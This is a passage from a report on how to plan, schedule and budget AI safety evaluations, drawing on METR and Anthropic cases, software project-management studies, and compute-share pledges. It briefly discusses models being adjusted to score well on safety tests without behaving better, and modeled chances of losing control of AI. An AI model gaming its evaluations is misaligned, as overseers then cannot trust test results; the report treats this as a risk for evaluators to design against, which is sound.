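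METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some models because they were far behind the strongest models of their day or needed major changes to their tools, and others because they were no longer publicly available. If a developer withdraws a model before the evaluator retests it, the evaluator can't make the comparison later, even with more funding.

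### A missed deadline

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. An early version set a three-month interval for evaluations. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) disclosed that the company had completed one round of evaluations three days late.

According to the full disclosure on Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), staff used the three days to improve elicitation. Some of the evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought neither omission was likely to have hidden much ability. In one domain, staff had also not designed the tests to establish a margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned,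 because their methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

The missing techniques are more worrying than the three days. A team short of time can meet its deadline by trying less hard to draw out the model's abilities. This can make the model look safer than it is, and unlike a late report, it won't show up in a record of completion dates.

Anthropic responded by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, to avoid rushed work. But the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, compared with 1.8 in three, so by the time the next evaluation is due, the last one describes a much weaker model than the current one. Whether the longer interval is better depends on how poor the rushed evaluations would have been.

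### Tests that became too easy

METR's main test suite went out of date within weeks of its expansion. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which at first made estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

On February 20, about three weeks after announcing its expanded task suite, METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". On May 8, 99 days after announcing the expansion, METR added a notice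 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The suite had many more long tasks than before, but the hardest still took people only about 30 hours, and too few tasks were beyond the strongest models. Adding more 10-hour tasks would make estimates for weaker models more precise but would not solve that problem.

Lee suggests adding tasks of 40, 80, 160 hours and so on, which would keep the test useful for "at least a couple more years". That now looks optimistic, because raising the ceiling from 30 hours to 160 adds about 2.4 doublings, or less than nine months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a 160-hour task, since they might have to leave their jobs to do it.

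### Studies overtaken by how people use AI

A test can also fail because the people in it have changed. In METR's first study of AI's effect on programmers, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a follow-up in August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. Each developer listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

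By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the follow-up gave an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or did other work while waiting for one, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

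In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, since the people and tasks most helped by AI were the most likely to be missing. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, but it thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI. The design had worked when developers were willing to give up AI for half their tasks, but by late 2025 many were no longer willing to.

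### A laboratory trial and its models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with potentially dangerous laboratory work. The research group Active Site asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models with the safety classifiers switched off.

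The trial's sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was released on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. One of the people who ran the trial wrote in a retrospective (METR, 2026) that four new frontier models launched during it.

The trial's results came out on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon on METR's software tasks was about twelve hours, compared with about two for o3. The trial could not show what difference the newer model would have made in a laboratory.

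The laboratory sessions took only eight weeks, so they didn't cause the delay. The whole project took a team of four more than a year, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. The UK institute allows several weeks for its heaviest tier, which can include studies like this. That looks realistic only if somebody has done most of the preparation beforehand.

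The trial's tasks also proved harder than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested, a problem unrelated to new models. The organizers expected 18.8% of people with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, compared with 40.4% of those with AI. In fact, 5 of 76 (6.6%) did so without AI and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would have needed about 440 people in each group to raise that chance to 90%. The same formula gives about 72 per group for the expected success rates, close to the 75 that the organizers calculated. On the second day, the organizers had to relax the rule for moving past the first task because too few people were passing it.

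Some of the findings will remain useful after the models tested are outdated. Later trials can use the 6.6% success rate without AI as a baseline. Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI got further through the procedures, even though they were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Their pooled estimate is that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper figure is useful evidence about untrained beginners using mid-2025 models, but Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case for frontier models.

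Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer studies might have resolved the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

### What these cases can and cannot support

The table sets out what people expected in each case and what they reported.

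| Work | Plan or expectation | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's thousand runs | About one day for the runs | At least one to two weeks for the whole round |
| BBQ at Anthropic | Existing code | One engineer-week of coding, within months of comparison |
| Outside audit of Anthropic's models | Straightforward | Full-time support from Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic's regular evaluations | Every three months | Three days late, with gaps in elicitation |
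| METR's expanded task suite | No stated lifespan | Unreliable above 16 hours after 99 days |
| METR's second productivity study | An updated estimate of AI's effect | Only weak evidence of its size |
| Biology trial | 18.8% and 40.4% success without and with AI | 6.6% and 5.2%, published 180 days after the last session |

Only Anthropic's regular evaluations have both a fixed deadline and an exact overrun, with the whole job taking 3% longer than planned. Averaging that figure with METR's ratio of one day to two weeks would be meaningless, because METR's ratio compares part of a job with the whole. None of the accounts gives both a planned budget and a final cost, so they don't show whether, for example, the $1.9 million biology trial went over budget.

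Almost all of this evidence comes from organizations describing their own work. They chose what to disclose, and some were also arguing for more funding or a policy change. People have little reason to write about an evaluation that finished on time and stayed useful, so the evidence probably overstates how often things go wrong. It may also leave out the worst failures, since teams don't have to report tests they abandon. These cases are good evidence of what causes delay but a very poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

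### Which delays money could have prevented

Money would probably have helped most with slow execution. More engineers could have made METR's infrastructure break less often, and more reviewers could have checked flagged runs sooner. The round would still have taken longer than a day, because staff have to learn how a new model behaves before they launch the main runs. Paying for spare staff would also have shortened the queue, and Anthropic might not have had to take people off its own evaluations to support the audit.

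Money has less effect on the construction of an evaluation once the work is under way. If BBQ's eight developers had worked on it full-time and divided the work perfectly, two person-years of work would have taken three months instead of six. Funding the work earlier would have saved more time than adding people later. A few more elicitation specialists might well have saved Anthropic its three days and perhaps filled some of the gaps in technique.

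METR's ability to add longer tasks to its suite depended partly on money, but even a generous budget would have kept the suite ahead of models for only a limited time. Higher pay would have kept some developers in the productivity study, but the others would still have been unwilling to give up AI. METR's ideas for a new design include shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

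METR's retrospective argues that the main barrier to the biology trial was finding capable people, especially to run operations, rather than cost. A larger pilot might have exposed the low success rates before the main trial began. Keeping the team together would make the next trial quicker, because the tasks and procedures now exist. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model once participants are in place is fairly easy. However, four new models launched in eight weeks, and these changes would not have prevented that.

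Spending money on protection before the evidence is complete can also make a delay less harmful. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025, before the trial had started, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026), an adviser on the policy at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky is unsure whether making the models so resistant to this kind of misuse was worth the effort. But the safeguards were already in place while Anthropic waited for the trial's results.

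## What studies of other projects say about planning up front or in steps

Few AI evaluations have both a published plan and a published outcome, so they can't show whether planning up front or in steps works better. Software engineering has thousands of finished projects with both, and software engineers have long argued about how much to decide before work starts. The results apply to AI safety only where the work is similar, and it differs in some important ways.

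### Fixing the plan, working in stages, or mixing the two

A team that plans up front settles the scope, budget and dates before it builds anything, and requires approval for later changes. Software people call this the waterfall approach, because work flows one way from requirements to design, code and testing. For the hypothetical $301,000 evaluation, the team would agree on all 50 tasks in January and expect a report in June.

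Agile methods commit a team to one short stage at a time. The team delivers something usable at the end of each stage and gets feedback before deciding what to do next. A stage's length and cost may be fixed, but the scope of the whole project stays open. The same evaluation might start with ten tasks, and the sponsor would look at the results before deciding whether the next ten should be harder or of a different kind.

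A mixed approach settles early whatever would be very expensive to change and lets people work in stages within those limits. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016), a study of software defects, describes this approach in US defense projects. Designers decide the basic architecture of a system such as an aircraft carrier early, because a bad decision there may cost too much to undo. Smaller teams can then develop the lift controls or radar displays step by step, as long as the connections between the parts are well defined.

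### Whether stages go with better results

In the largest survey, which covered 1,002 projects in several industries, Serrador and Pinto (2015, *Does Agile work?*) found that using agile methods was associated with greater success, measured by efficiency and the satisfaction of the people the project was for. In a sample that large, a correlation of 0.06 would be statistically significant but explain less than half a percent of the variation in success. The size of the effect is therefore much more useful to a planner than its direction.

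The way the survey collected its data is a bigger weakness. According to *Does agile work?*, a summary from the Association for Project Management, members of a professional institute and of LinkedIn groups filled in an online questionnaire, each describing one more successful and one less successful project. They already knew how each project had ended when they described how it was run. Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian researcher who has run several such surveys, warns that people tend to label a failed project "not true agile". He also cites an experiment in which believers in agile methods found support for them in random project data.

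The agile projects in the survey often had as much early planning as the others, so the survey did not compare planning with no planning. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change?* (2018), a later survey about changing requirements, cites Serrador and Pinto's work on 1,002 projects as finding that the most successful ones put the most effort into specifying requirements before they started. The two findings are compatible if good teams plan carefully at the start and then keep replanning.

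Reviews before Jørgensen (2018) found little or no evidence that agile methods suited large projects. For *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, Jørgensen asked people at a seminar in Oslo about their last project and got 101 usable answers. Respondents rated how agile the project had been on a five-point scale. Jørgensen counted a project as acceptable if the respondent rated it at least acceptable on client benefits, cost control and time control.

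| Budget | Agile | Partly agile | Not agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 72% of 18 | 60% of 20 | 60% of 10 |
| €1–10 million | 46% of 15 | 40% of 5 | 0% of 6 |
| Over €10 million | 67% of 9 | 60% of 15 | 0% of 3 |

For small projects the method made little difference. Above €1 million, 13 of 24 agile projects were acceptable and none of the nine non-agile ones were. But nine is a very small sample. Even if 28% of all non-agile projects that size were acceptable, a random sample of nine would include none about one time in twenty. The sample was not random either, since it came from people who chose to attend a seminar on managing software projects. More competent clients and suppliers may also prefer agile methods, in which case the results partly reflect competence. People on the client side rated 66% of projects acceptable, compared with 46% on the supplier side, so the results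 depend heavily on who gives the ratings.

The middle column is the most useful for anyone considering a mixed plan. Partly agile projects did nearly as well as fully agile ones at every size. However, Jørgensen counts any project that scored 3 out of 5 as partly agile, and the label doesn't show which parts of the plan those teams had fixed.

Other comparisons point the same way, but their evidence is not much stronger. *How project management approach impact project success?* sorted 227 project professionals into agile, hybrid and traditional groups based on their answers, and found that the agile approach had a larger positive effect on success. An older comparison of 42 software projects, based on interviews with managers, found that effort exceeded the estimate by an average of 9% with flexible methods and 29% with sequential ones. The median schedule overrun was 6% for both. Flexible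 methods may therefore have saved those teams some work without helping the typical project finish closer to its planned date. The date may well matter more than the work saved when an evaluation has to inform a release.

### When the requirements change

The usual argument for working in stages is that nobody knows all the requirements at the start. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change?* tested this by comparing projects in which more than 30% of the requirements had changed with the rest. It surveyed 70 projects, each described by a manager or developer who had worked on it. A project counted as successful only if the respondent rated its client benefits, technical quality, cost, time and efficiency all as successful or better.

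Among agile projects, the success rate was 31% with many changes and 15% with fewer. Each group had only about 26 projects, so the difference is roughly eight successes versus four. Among non-agile projects, the rate was 25% with fewer changes and zero with many, but only four projects had many changes. The survey counted projects using mixed methods as non-agile, so it can't show whether a mixed plan copes well with change.

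In the survey, agile projects gained from many changes only if they delivered working software to production, or to users for evaluation, more than four times a year. A team that held short planning meetings but showed users nothing for a year would not have met that threshold. The survey doesn't show whether frequent delivery caused the success or was a sign of something else, such as a client who took a close interest.

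Most earlier research found that projects that changed more had more problems, including worse cost control, less reliable products and less satisfied users. Most of that research covered projects that weren't agile, so the older and newer findings may both be right about the projects they covered.

The source of the change seems to matter as well. Among agile projects with many changes, 22% had serious problems when the changes came from what people learned during the work, 50% when they came from outside, and 60% when they arose because the team hadn't analyzed the requirements well enough at the start. The groups are small, and some projects had changes for several reasons. But the pattern makes sense, because changes based on lessons learned usually improve the product, whereas an outside change can make finished work useless.

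AI evaluators face both kinds of change. A team may learn that its tasks are confusing and write better ones. If a successor to the model it is testing comes out halfway through the project, the change comes from outside, and the survey gives no reason to think that short stages would prevent the disruption. They would, however, limit how much work the team had finished on the old model before it noticed.

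### Figures that a planner should not use

The best-known numbers on software failure come from the Standish Group, a research company whose 1994 *Chaos* report put the success rate of software projects at 16%. The report counted a project as successful if it was finished on time, on budget and with the features originally specified. People have quoted the figure ever since as proof of a crisis in software management.

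Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object that this definition measures only how well people forecast cost, time and functionality, and ignores whether the software was useful. It is also one-sided, because a project that costs half its estimate counts as a success while one that costs 5% more than its estimate does not, even though the first estimate was much less accurate. Managers can meet this standard by asking for too much money and time, and a company that rewards them for meeting it will end up with worse estimates. The overall percentage then combines forecasts from organizations that pad their estimates and organizations that don't, in unknown proportions. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the same definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in those projects.

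An AI safety team could do very well under the 1994 definition by promising a short list of easy tests, asking for twice the money it needed, and finishing early.

Standish later added satisfactory results to its definition of success. Jørgensen thinks the change may make the newer figures more useful but remains wary of the company's survey methods. The 2016 report gave failure rates for the largest projects of 42% with waterfall and 23% with agile methods. For the smallest, the rates were 11% and 4%. Jørgensen takes this as a sign that the advantage of agile methods grows with project size. The gap does grow, from 7 percentage points to 19, but the relative advantage shrinks. Small waterfall projects failed nearly three times as often as small agile ones, while large waterfall projects failed less than twice as often as large agile ones.

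The figures cited against agile methods are also weak. ITPro's *‘It’s time to question agile’s cult following’* reports a claim that agile projects are 268% more likely to go wrong than others, based on a survey of some 600 software engineers for a book called *Impact Engineering*. If that were generally true, agile projects would fail 3.7 times as often as the rest, which is possible only if the rest fail at most 27% of the time. In Jørgensen's sample, 40% of even the small non-agile projects fell short on at least one measure. Surveys can give almost any answer depending on how they define failure, so neither the 16% nor the 268% is a sound basis for a budget.

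### Why the average overrun misleads

Measured costs are better evidence than opinions about whether a project succeeded. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated. The average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, and the highest was 280, for a small software customization budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

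The gap between the median and the average comes from a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. Among those, the chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds x is

P(ratio > x) = (x/2)^(−1.3).

At x = 4 the formula gives 41%, so a project that has already cost twice its estimate has a 41% chance of reaching four times the estimate. One that has reached four times has the same chance of reaching eight. If overruns followed a bell curve, each further doubling would quickly become almost impossible. Above ten times the estimate, the real overruns were even worse than the formula implies.

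By the same formula, the 495 projects past the doubling point, about 11% of the sample, cost an average of 8.7 times their estimate. If all the others had cost exactly what managers estimated, those 495 would raise the overall average to 1.8 times the estimate.

That makes the average a poor guide for a single project. A sponsor who multiplied the $301,000 evaluation by 1.8 would set aside $542,000. That is far too much for the typical project and far too little for one in the tail, which would cost $2.6 million at 8.7 times the estimate. The average is also unstable, because one new extreme case can shift it noticeably. In this data, the largest overrun a planner should expect grows roughly as the number of projects to the power 0.77, so it would be about six times as large with ten times as many projects.

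Personal experience misleads for the same reason. A team that has finished ten such projects has about a one-in-three chance of never having seen costs double. A team in that position could honestly report that its estimates had always been reasonable.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had smaller samples for working time and schedules. The last column shows the chance of a further doubling, calculated from their fitted curves.

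| Measure | Projects | Tail begins at actual ÷ estimate of | Chance that a project past that point goes twice as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 41% |
| Working time | 158 | 1.49 | 33% |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 20% |

Schedules have the thinnest tail of the three, so a sponsor should expect an evaluation to take eight times as long as planned less often than it costs eight times as much.

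The sample probably makes projects look better than they are. It leaves out terminated projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share records. About half the projects came from US government agencies. The data also don't distinguish agile projects from waterfall ones, so they don't show whether working in stages makes extreme outcomes less likely.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the heavy tail in real project costs comes from problems spreading between connected parts of a system. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them unconnected and one connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. The simulated total costs had a similar heavy tail. This shows only that chain reactions could produce the pattern. The simulation took its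 largest possible overrun from the real data and assumed that each affected component went over by the same amount.

However, the idea fits what evaluators describe. A hundred tasks may depend on one scaffold, and a fault there can spoil all of them, while a fault in one task spoils only that task, so the scaffold should get the earliest and most careful testing.

Some costs in an evaluation budget can't have a heavy tail, because the evaluator can cap them. With a $200 limit on each attempt, the nine-model run of AutoformBench could not have cost more than about $614,000, five times its actual cost. Task design and repairs have no such limit. Dividing the work into stages can provide one, but only if the sponsor is prepared to stop paying at the end of a stage.

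### Whether late fixes cost more

The traditional case for planning up front rests largely on a claim by the software engineer Barry Boehm. In the 1970s and early 1980s, he published curves showing that an error in the requirements could cost up to a hundred times as much to fix late in a large project as at the start. The argument is that one wrong sentence in a specification leads to hundreds of lines of code, plus tests and manuals, that all have to change.

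Menzies and colleagues traced the evidence and found that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or related work. The book's data came from large systems built in the punch-card era at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defense contractor TRW. The original data points are no longer available. Boehm's own figures showed a much flatter curve for small projects.

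The researchers then checked 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded at which stage each defect arose and at which stage they removed it. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix during a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, near the end. Coding mistakes took 10 minutes to fix in a code review and 16 in acceptance testing, when users try the product. The only clear statistical difference was for mistakes made in planning, which took three times as long to fix in the first tests of the code as in a requirements review.

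The fix times varied so much that the analysis could easily have missed a doubling, though it was very unlikely to miss a hundredfold rise.

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method with coaches and frequent reviews, and two of the four authors worked at the institute that developed it. Most projects were small, with a median team size of six people and a median length of 61 days. The analysis did not account for how serious each defect was. It calculated the time per fix by dividing the time for a whole review or test by the number of defects removed, so a typing error and a design flaw found in the same review were counted as taking equally long to fix.

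Most importantly for AI, the data don't cover the period after delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, although they gave no raw figures. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old rule may still hold for complex systems and for software where failure is very costly.

In a missile defense system with a million lines of code, changes to the design took only about twice the effort of changes to the code, and the effort needed to fix a mistake rose only slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the developers dealing with the risky parts of the architecture first. The effort a fix takes seems to depend more on how much other work relies on the mistake than on when the fix is made.

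For an AI developer, that means sorting possible problems by what would have to change to fix them. Engineers can adjust a misuse filter without changing the model. A harmful tendency that comes from the training data may require a new training run and new tests afterward. Tests that could reveal this second kind of problem are worth paying for early, even if they are rough, while a detailed test of the filter can wait until the product is nearly final.

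### Testing a product that is already in production

Buyers who don't wait for test results may have to pay to fix what they have already bought. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported one such case in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013). The Defense Department was buying hundreds of the fighter aircraft while flight testing was still years from completion, and the program expected to spend $1.7 billion on rework to fix problems that the testing had uncovered.

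Testing and production overlapped because waiting for every test would have delayed the aircraft and left the production lines idle. But each problem then had to be fixed both in the design and in the aircraft already built. After every design change, some of which came from their own findings, the testers also had to work out which earlier test results still applied.

People who test a model while its developer keeps training it are in much the same position. Their plan should include money to repeat the tests that a fix is most likely to affect, because they can't tell whether retraining fixed a flaw or caused a new problem without testing again.

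The comparison does not hold for the cost of the repair itself. A company that serves a model from its own computers can update it for every customer at once, so it has nothing like a fleet to recall. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can keep using the old copies forever. A repair also can't undo harm that the model has already helped someone cause.

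### How much of this applies to AI safety

Working in stages suits the parts of an evaluation that a team can only learn how to do by doing them. In the $301,000 example, a first stage of ten tasks would cost about $70,000, including all the work on elicitation. If the model passed every task, the sponsor would know that the other 40 had to be harder and would still have more than three-quarters of the money. A team that wrote all 50 tasks first would have spent most of its $248,000 for task design and human baselines before finding this out.

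Replanning takes time, but the amount looks manageable. Teams in the study by Menzies and colleagues typically spent about a day a month, or 5% of their time, on launching and replanning work. The survey of changing requirements classed more than four deliveries a year as frequent. A planner who can tolerate the time horizon growing by only half between deliveries needs about six a year, or one every two months.

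Some decisions can't be made in stages. Agile methods depend on being able to correct one stage in the next, as when users dislike a screen layout. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it needs complete evidence before it decides, based on a fixed list of tests and a fixed standard for passing them. A release to a few customers is easier to reverse and leaves more room to learn in stages, if the company is willing to withdraw the model.

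Independent testing is harder to combine with frequent delivery. Agile teams do well partly because builders see problems quickly. In a safety evaluation, however, builders who see every result may adjust the model to the test, deliberately or not, so that its score improves more than its behavior. But completely separating testers from builders can weaken elicitation, as it did in the outside audit of Anthropic's models. One compromise is to pay for two sets of tasks, a practice set whose results are shared with builders at every stage and a separate set that they don't see until the final test.

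The most serious problem is flexible scope. When an agile project runs short of time, the team drops the least valuable features and delivers the rest. One earlier survey found that agile projects with a flexible scope succeeded almost twice as often as those without. But such surveys count cost and time control as part of success, so a project can improve its rating by doing less. Clients notice when ordinary software lacks a feature, but a product looks the same when a team drops a safety test, and any danger the test might have revealed stays hidden. Anthropic ran one round of evaluations without some basic elicitation techniques, which shows how easily safety work can be left out even when nobody decides to cut the scope.

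*SafeScrum* (Hanssen, Stålhane and Myklebust, 2018) describes a version of Scrum, a popular agile method, for systems whose failure could injure people. The team lists safety requirements separately from features. It can reorder or drop features at each stage, but it must check every change against the safety list, which stays fairly stable. People outside the development team assess whether the product meets the safety requirements.

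An AI developer could do something similar. The fixed list might include a rule that nobody releases the model until red-teamers have attacked its filters with the tools and permissions that customers will have. The team could leave the choice of attacks open and revise it every few weeks.

This works best when engineers can list the dangers at the start. A railway signaling team knows that two trains must not enter the same section of track, and that will still be true when the project ends. AI developers can't be as confident that their list is complete, because a more capable model may be dangerous in ways that nobody had thought to test. They need to be able to add to the list at every stage. Removing an item should be harder, and the decision should belong to somebody who isn't responsible for meeting the release date.

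The surveys of agile methods described here covered cost, time, quality and client satisfaction, but none measured whether the finished product harmed anyone. There is thus a fairly good case for planning AI safety work in stages to avoid wasting money on the wrong tests. The case for a fixed safety list rests on engineering practice and common sense, since no study here compared outcomes with and without one.

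## Deciding how much testing is enough

A team with a fixed list of safety tests still has to decide how much effort to put into each one. Some researchers and companies have proposed setting aside a fixed share of the budget. A planner can also base the amount of work on the harm it could prevent, or keep testing until another day of testing would cost more than it saves.

### Fixed shares of the budget

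In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, but disbanded the team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

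One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, the share the New Yorker reported would have been on schedule. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, so work by other teams could count toward it.

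The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's compute will be 10% of the total in one year and just over 1% in four.

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Developers publish too little to show how far they are from that share. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that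 it plans to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor such figures.

OpenAI has said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research compute.

### A share of what

When a testing budget is set as a percentage of spending, the choice of which spending to count can matter more than the percentage. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of AI companies' research compute spending goes to the final training runs for released models. They put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

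OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year. A 20% promise would have been worth about $1 billion if it covered all research compute, but only $96 million if it covered final training runs.

The next table applies Anthropic's 6% to Epoch AI's estimates of the company's 2025 spending, which gives about $246 million for safety. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 6% comes from one week in 2026 and the first row uses OpenAI's ratio for final training runs.

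| Compared with | Size | $246 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.4 billion | about 60% |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | 6% |
| All compute, including customers' use | $6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | 2.5% |

A company could truthfully publish any of these four percentages. Measuring in dollars or chip-hours can also change the percentage. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computing. A team that gets the oldest chips can receive its full share of chip-hours but much less than its share of computing.

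### What a share protects, and what it misses

The main advantage of reserving a share of compute for safety work is that nobody has to argue for it again when a launch is close and every team wants the same chips. This works only if managers can't override the share. Superalignment's compute depended on quarterly budgets and, according to Kahn's sources, on the standing of one of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever. When he stopped working at the company, the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure compute for it.

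Voluntary commitments can also weaken over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits.

A share of compute is at least fairly easy to check. Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

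A model by Gan also gives some theoretical support for committing early to a share of compute for safety. In the model, a developer divides compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the starting scenario, 5% goes to safety and there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate. Raising the safety share to about 15% and holding it there lowers the modeled chance to 58%.

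Gan then worked out what a developer would lose by fixing the shares before it knew how productive safety research would be. In the ten of 13 cases where safety research did not also make models more capable, the fixed share did at most 0.15 percentage points worse at the main budget than a share chosen with full knowledge. In the other three cases, the loss was as much as 5.9 points. Spending more of the safety compute early, rather than holding the share constant, cut the chance of catastrophe from 58% to 51%. If the scenario is roughly right, a planner should worry more about spending safety compute too late than about choosing exactly the right share.

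The most basic objection to shares is that they measure inputs. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its 6% doesn't measure the company's total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Most of the cost of the hypothetical $301,000 evaluation, for example, is people's time, so a company could double the number of experts reading transcripts without changing its compute share.

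A developer can also raise a reported share of compute by relabeling work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a developer might disclose, with 64% of compute going to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. If the developer relabeled one-sixteenth of its capability research as "other research", that category would double to 8% without any additional safety work.

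To prevent this, Dean and Larsen would count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. An outside auditor would verify the totals, and the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not counted as capability research. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would still be larger than the 4% the auditor was trying to verify.

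Reserving a share of the budget for safety work seems most useful as a minimum, with a written definition of what the share is measured against and someone outside the product team checking what gets counted as safety work. The share can't show whether a particular model has had enough testing. Doubling the training budget doesn't necessarily produce a model that needs twice as much testing, and a cheap new tool might mean that an old model needs much more.

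### Sizing the work by the expected loss

Computer security has a well-known model for relating spending to risk. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published it in 2002 to work out how much a company should pay to protect its information. Let L be the loss from a breach, v the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing, and S(z) the chance after it spends an amount z. The net benefit is

(v − S(z)) × L − z.

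The company should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas for how spending reduces the probability of a loss. In both, the best amount to spend was never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected with no spending.

The 37% is easy to derive for one of those families, in which each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage. Then S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives

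z* = ln(kvL) / k.

The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss vL, is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e when x equals e. If x is below 1, the best amount is zero.

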